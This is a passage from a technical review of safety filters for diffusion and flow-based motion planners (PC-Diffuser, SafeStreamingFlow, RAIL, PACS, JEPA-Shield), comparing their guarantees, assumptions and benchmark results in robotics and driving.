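The 68 scenarios were chosen because the base planner collided in them, which biases the comparison against it. Any change to the planner would probably avoid some of those collisions, and testing on these scenarios alone cannot detect new collisions where the base planner was safe. The full test sets provide a partial check. On all of Val14, PC-Diffuser scored 0.88 and the base planner 0.83. On Test14-hard, a set of 280 difficult scenarios, they scored 0.78 and 0.69. The 68 scenarios make up about 7% of Val14, so their improvement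 from 0 to 0.59 accounts for about 0.04 of the 0.05 gain there. The average score on the other scenarios therefore changed little. Ku and Lyu give no collision rates for the full sets.

The comparison with the other methods also has problems. Ku and Lyu ran all of them, and the percentages do not fit a single set of scenarios. PC-Diffuser's 10.29% is 7 of 68, but 74.29% is 52 of 70 and matches no whole number out of 68. The three SafeDiffuser figures also fit 70. The figures of 79.29%, 16.91% and 21.32% each require a collision count ending in one half, perhaps because one of nuPlan's metrics can take the value 0.5. The discrepancy needs an explanation, though two extra scenarios could not account for the gap between 10% and 74%.

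Ku and Lyu attribute the remaining collisions to simulated drivers who sometimes converge on the car from all sides. A filter that can only slow the car down offers little protection then.

### Filtering only the next action

A planner can also certify the next action and leave the rest of the plan unconstrained. In *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics*, Jang, Ancha and colleagues (2026) train a flow whose sampling time is the same as planning time, so each sampling step produces the next state rather than a cleaner version of the whole plan. A simple controller computes the action that would reach that state, and a high-order barrier filter changes the action only as much as safety requires.

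Experiments compared the SafeStreamingFlow planner with others on Hopper under a height limit and in a simulated warehouse. All the plans used for the table satisfied the constraints, and the violation rates are for the executed motion.

| Planner | Hopper: violations | Score | Warehouse: violations | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDiffuser | 85% | 16.6 | 19% | 34% |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 99% | 13.5 | 11% | 38% |
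| SafeStreamingFlow | 0% | 51.4 | 1% | 51% |

The filter reduced performance only slightly. Without it, the same planner scored 57.4 on Hopper and succeeded in 54% of warehouse runs. The filter took 7 milliseconds per action on Hopper, compared with about a second for SafeDiffuser.

These results depend on measuring the true state before each action. On one of two racing tracks, SafeStreamingFlow generated its whole trajectory from the model before the car moved. Every plan was safe, but the violation rate during execution was still 20%, down from 97% without the filter. Jang and colleagues do not prove that the filter will always find a safe action. In the largest maze it sometimes found none, and a few runs violated the barrier.

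### RAIL: a way to stop before every move

A backup plan keeps a filter from running out of safe actions. For a cart on a rail, the filter checks before each move that the cart could still stop safely afterwards. If the cart is travelling at 4 metres per second and needs 4 metres to stop, it may continue at that speed for another 0.1 seconds only if the wall is at least 4.4 metres away.

Jung, Anthony and colleagues (2024), in *RAIL*, apply this idea to diffusion policies, which generate a short sequence of actions from the current observation. The filter works as follows:

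1. Take the first 8 or 16 of the 32 actions that the policy proposes.
2. Compute a region that contains everything the robot could touch during those actions, and check that it does not overlap an obstacle.
3. Search for a safe stopping manoeuvre from the state the robot would then be in.
4. If both checks succeed, execute the actions and store the stopping manoeuvre. Otherwise, execute the manoeuvre stored earlier.

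The safety argument is by induction. The robot starts with a verified way to stop, and replaces it only with a verified move followed by another verified stop. The inductive step also covers the motion between waypoints, which most guarantees for samplers leave out.

The table shows averages over 300 maze runs and 250 pick-and-place runs for each method. ACT is a non-diffusion policy. The maze tests applied safety rules that the demonstrations had not followed.

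| Task | Method | Reached goal | Reached goal safely | Time steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | Diffusion policy | 100% | 15% | 278 |
| Medium maze | Guided diffusion policy | 100% | 18% | 285 |
| Medium maze | Backup planner alone | 58% | 58% | 692 |
| Medium maze | Diffusion policy with RAIL | 97% | 97% | 310 |
| Pick and place | Diffusion policy | 78% | 58% | 723 |
| Pick and place | Diffusion policy with RAIL | 68% | 68% | 1,385 |
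| Pick and place | ACT | 74% | 62% | 1,435 |
| Pick and place | ACT with RAIL | 58% | 58% | 1,294 |

RAIL eliminated collisions in every task. In the maze, it reduced performance only slightly. In pick-and-place, the diffusion policy completed fewer tasks and took almost twice as long, because the filter kept rejecting motions it generated. The policy had learned to push clutter aside, which the constraints forbid. Its rate of safe success still rose from 58% to 68%, while the rate for ACT fell from 62% to 58%.

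The interval between checks also mattered. Jung and colleagues tested eight configurations of each policy. Checking every 8 actions, RAIL raised the diffusion policy's safe success by an average of 9 percentage points. Checking every 16 actions, it raised it by an average of 2 points, with changes for individual configurations ranging from a 14-point loss to a 10-point gain.

The guarantee assumes that the filter knows the robot's true state and the objects' positions, and can predict the next observation while the robot is still moving. The swept region also depends on a maximum joint acceleration, taken from the demonstrations plus a small allowance. If the backup manoeuvre or an unusual plan accelerates harder than this, the region may be too small. A real Franka arm carried out the task safely among stationary wine glasses and stacked blocks, but Jung and colleagues give no success rate.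 Each plan took 0.42 seconds, which is slow for an environment with moving people.

### PACS: slowing down along the path

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) presents PACS, a filter designed for robots working near people. PACS turns the policy's proposed actions into a smooth trajectory within the robot's speed, acceleration and jerk limits. Up to a thousand times per second, it then checks a short piece of this trajectory followed by braking along the same path. The robot executes the piece if the check succeeds, and otherwise carries out the last braking motion that passed.

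The check compares everywhere the robot could be with everywhere the person could be. Suppose the person's hand can move at 2 metres per second and the robot arm needs 0.2 seconds and 0.1 metres to stop. The hand could move 0.4 metres in that time, so the arm must start braking when they are 0.5 metres apart, plus a margin for measurement error, sensor delay and tracking error. The guarantee requires bounds on these errors, the delay, and the person's speed and acceleration.

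PACS supports two definitions of safety. Under the stricter one, the robot must be stationary whenever contact is possible, though a person can still walk into it. The other allows contact if the robot's kinetic energy is below a limit for the body part involved. Neither definition applies directly to driving, where *PC-Diffuser* points out that emergency braking can itself be dangerous.

The simulations used three manipulation tasks with a ball moving over the table. Each percentage comes from 100 runs.

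| Method | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller, no filter | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
| PACS controller, braking disabled | 92% | 83% | 34% | 70% |
| Barrier function filter | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| PACS, no contact while moving | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |
| PACS, low-energy contact allowed | 93% | 85% | 38% | 72% |

Braking had almost no effect on success. However, replacing the original controller with PACS also means controlling joint angles instead of the hand's position, and that conversion alone probably lowered the average success rate from 91% to 70%.

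On a real Franka arm, a diffusion policy sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a hand and brought a fork to an artificial face. A flow-matching policy attempted only the handover. Average success was 79% without the PACS filter and 80% with it, over 30 runs for each setting. The robot violated its constraints 56% of the time without PACS and never with it. These violations are moments when contact was possible in the worst case, whether or not it occurred.

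In the sorting task, a barrier function filter succeeded in 43% of runs, compared with 80% for PACS. The barrier filter pushed the arm off its path into positions that the demonstrations did not cover, and the policy often failed to recover. PACS keeps the arm on its path, and a slow or stationary arm does not give the policy unfamiliar inputs because the policy does not receive velocities.

Staying on the path works only if the obstacle eventually moves. If the point robot used such a filter on its straight plan, it would stop at the edge of the disc and stay there. Römer and colleagues leave static obstacles to future work on replanning.

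*Certify, Then Select* (2026) describes a related failure. An ordinary filter kept a robot out of a forbidden zone, but the robot stalled at the zone's edge because the policy had never learned to continue from there. The paper proposes drawing several action sequences from the unchanged policy, selecting one that passes the safety check and is likely to complete the task, and using the filter only if none passes.

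Backup plans can also make a filter too cautious. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review of three such filters, points out that these filters evaluate the policy's action by what would happen if the backup took over right after it. If the only backup is to brake in a straight line, the filter can reject a fast turn that would have been safe to complete.

### Safety margins from data

PACS relies on error bounds that must never fail. Conformal prediction replaces them with a margin that holds with a chosen probability. Suppose the point robot executes n plans and, for each one, someone records the largest distance between the robot and its plan. For a permitted failure probability α, the margin q is the value at rank

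⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

when the distances are sorted from smallest to largest. With 99 runs and α = 0.05, q is the 95th smallest distance. The next run then stays within q of its plan with a probability of at least 95%, whatever the distribution of the errors.

The runs must be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information and the new run comes from the same process as the others. This is hard to satisfy with a corrected planner. If the calibration runs cross open floor and the new plan bends tightly around a disc, the new run's tracking errors may be larger than those in the calibration runs. Adding the margin to the constraints also changes the plans, so the old runs may no longer be representative.

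Certifying a low failure probability takes a lot of data. A margin that allows one failure in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 runs, and with exactly 9,999 the margin equals the largest error observed.

Researchers have calibrated several kinds of error. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) places calibrated regions around the predicted positions of other moving agents, and its predictive controller avoids those regions. PC-Diffuser has no comparable allowance for errors in its traffic predictions. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) calibrates the gap between the trajectory that an approximate model predicts and the true one, then shrinks the safe set by that amount. PlanCP, an early method for diffusion models, combines conformal prediction with diffusion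 dynamics models, according to the review *Diffusion Model for Planning* (2024).

*Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (Chang and Ahmed, 2026) calibrates the clearance that results from the trajectory the planner selects. The experiments used 300 nuPlan sessions and PDM-Closed, which is not a diffusion planner, but the method could apply to any planner that stays unchanged after calibration. With a single traffic prediction, the correction for a 10% failure probability was 1.43 metres. When the planner averaged over the worst of several predictions, the correction fell to 0.03 metres, and the share of trajectories certified as collision-free rose from 68.7% to 87.3%.

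The certificate can be wrong in at most 10% of all sessions. If every error fell among the 87.3% of trajectories with a certificate, about 11.5% of those could still be unsafe.

### A statistical margin inside a diffusion-style planner

*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) combines a conformal margin with a backup plan. It uses a learned model to predict a vehicle's motion from camera images. Like MD-COAS, it plans by averaging sampled action sequences instead of using a trained denoiser, so its results show how the protection works but not how it would affect a learned planner.

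*Safe Model Predictive Diffusion with Shielding* (Kim, Majd and colleagues, 2025) applies a shield to every sample during denoising. The shield starts with a valid backup, then tests progressively longer initial parts of the proposed sequence, each followed by a stop. It replaces the sample with the last valid combination before the first failure. The planner repeats the test on the final average because an average of safe sequences can be unsafe. For example, averaging a route above a disc with one below it can produce a route through the disc.

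JEPA-Shield runs these tests on tubes around the predicted motion, with widths set from 1,000 calibration trajectories at α = 0.05. In simulated parking tests, the full method had no unsafe episodes in 288 trials, and its success rates were 84.4% for a car, 82.3% for a tractor with a trailer and 99.0% for a car in a photorealistic scene. With the trailer, the version without backup protection succeeded in 60.4% of trials and was unsafe in 34.4%. The version with backup protection but no tubes succeeded in 72.9% and had some unsafe episodes.

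The guarantee is narrower than these results. It covers a single plan executed without replanning, and only at the ends of 0.2-second action blocks, but the vehicle replans after every block. If each plan has a 5% probability of failing, the sum of these probabilities reaches 100% after 20 plans, or four seconds, and no longer gives a useful limit. The calibration trajectories also follow recorded actions, whereas the planner searches for actions with low predicted cost and may therefore favour actions whose cost the model underestimates. The guarantee also does not cover errors in locating the obstacles.

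### Inside or outside the sampler

The table compares what each method verifies and what happens when the proposed motion fails the check.

| Method | Motion covered | Main assumptions | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC-Diffuser | Simulated drive along the whole plan | Correct vehicle model and traffic predictions, unlimited braking | Slack allows a violation |
| SafeStreamingFlow | Next action | Correct model, a safe action always exists | No safe action |
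| RAIL | Next few actions and a stop, in continuous time | True state known, bounded acceleration, static obstacles | Stored stopping manoeuvre |
| PACS | Next piece of the path and a stop, in continuous time | Bounded errors, limits on how people move | Last verified braking motion |
| JEPA-Shield | One plan, at block ends, with 95% probability | Exchangeable runs, correct obstacle map | Stored backup |

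An external filter gives the stronger guarantee because it does not depend on the network or on whether a solver succeeds during sampling. It can reject any proposal and substitute a verified action. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), such a filter still needs up-to-date state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions that the robot can carry out, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

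Correcting the plan inside the sampler, by contrast, lets the network adapt the rest of the plan to the correction, so the planner can go around an obstacle instead of stopping in front of it. If an external filter then checks the result, the sampler doesn't have to guarantee safety, only generate motions that the filter will usually accept. Jung and colleagues suggest building the filter into the planning process for this reason.
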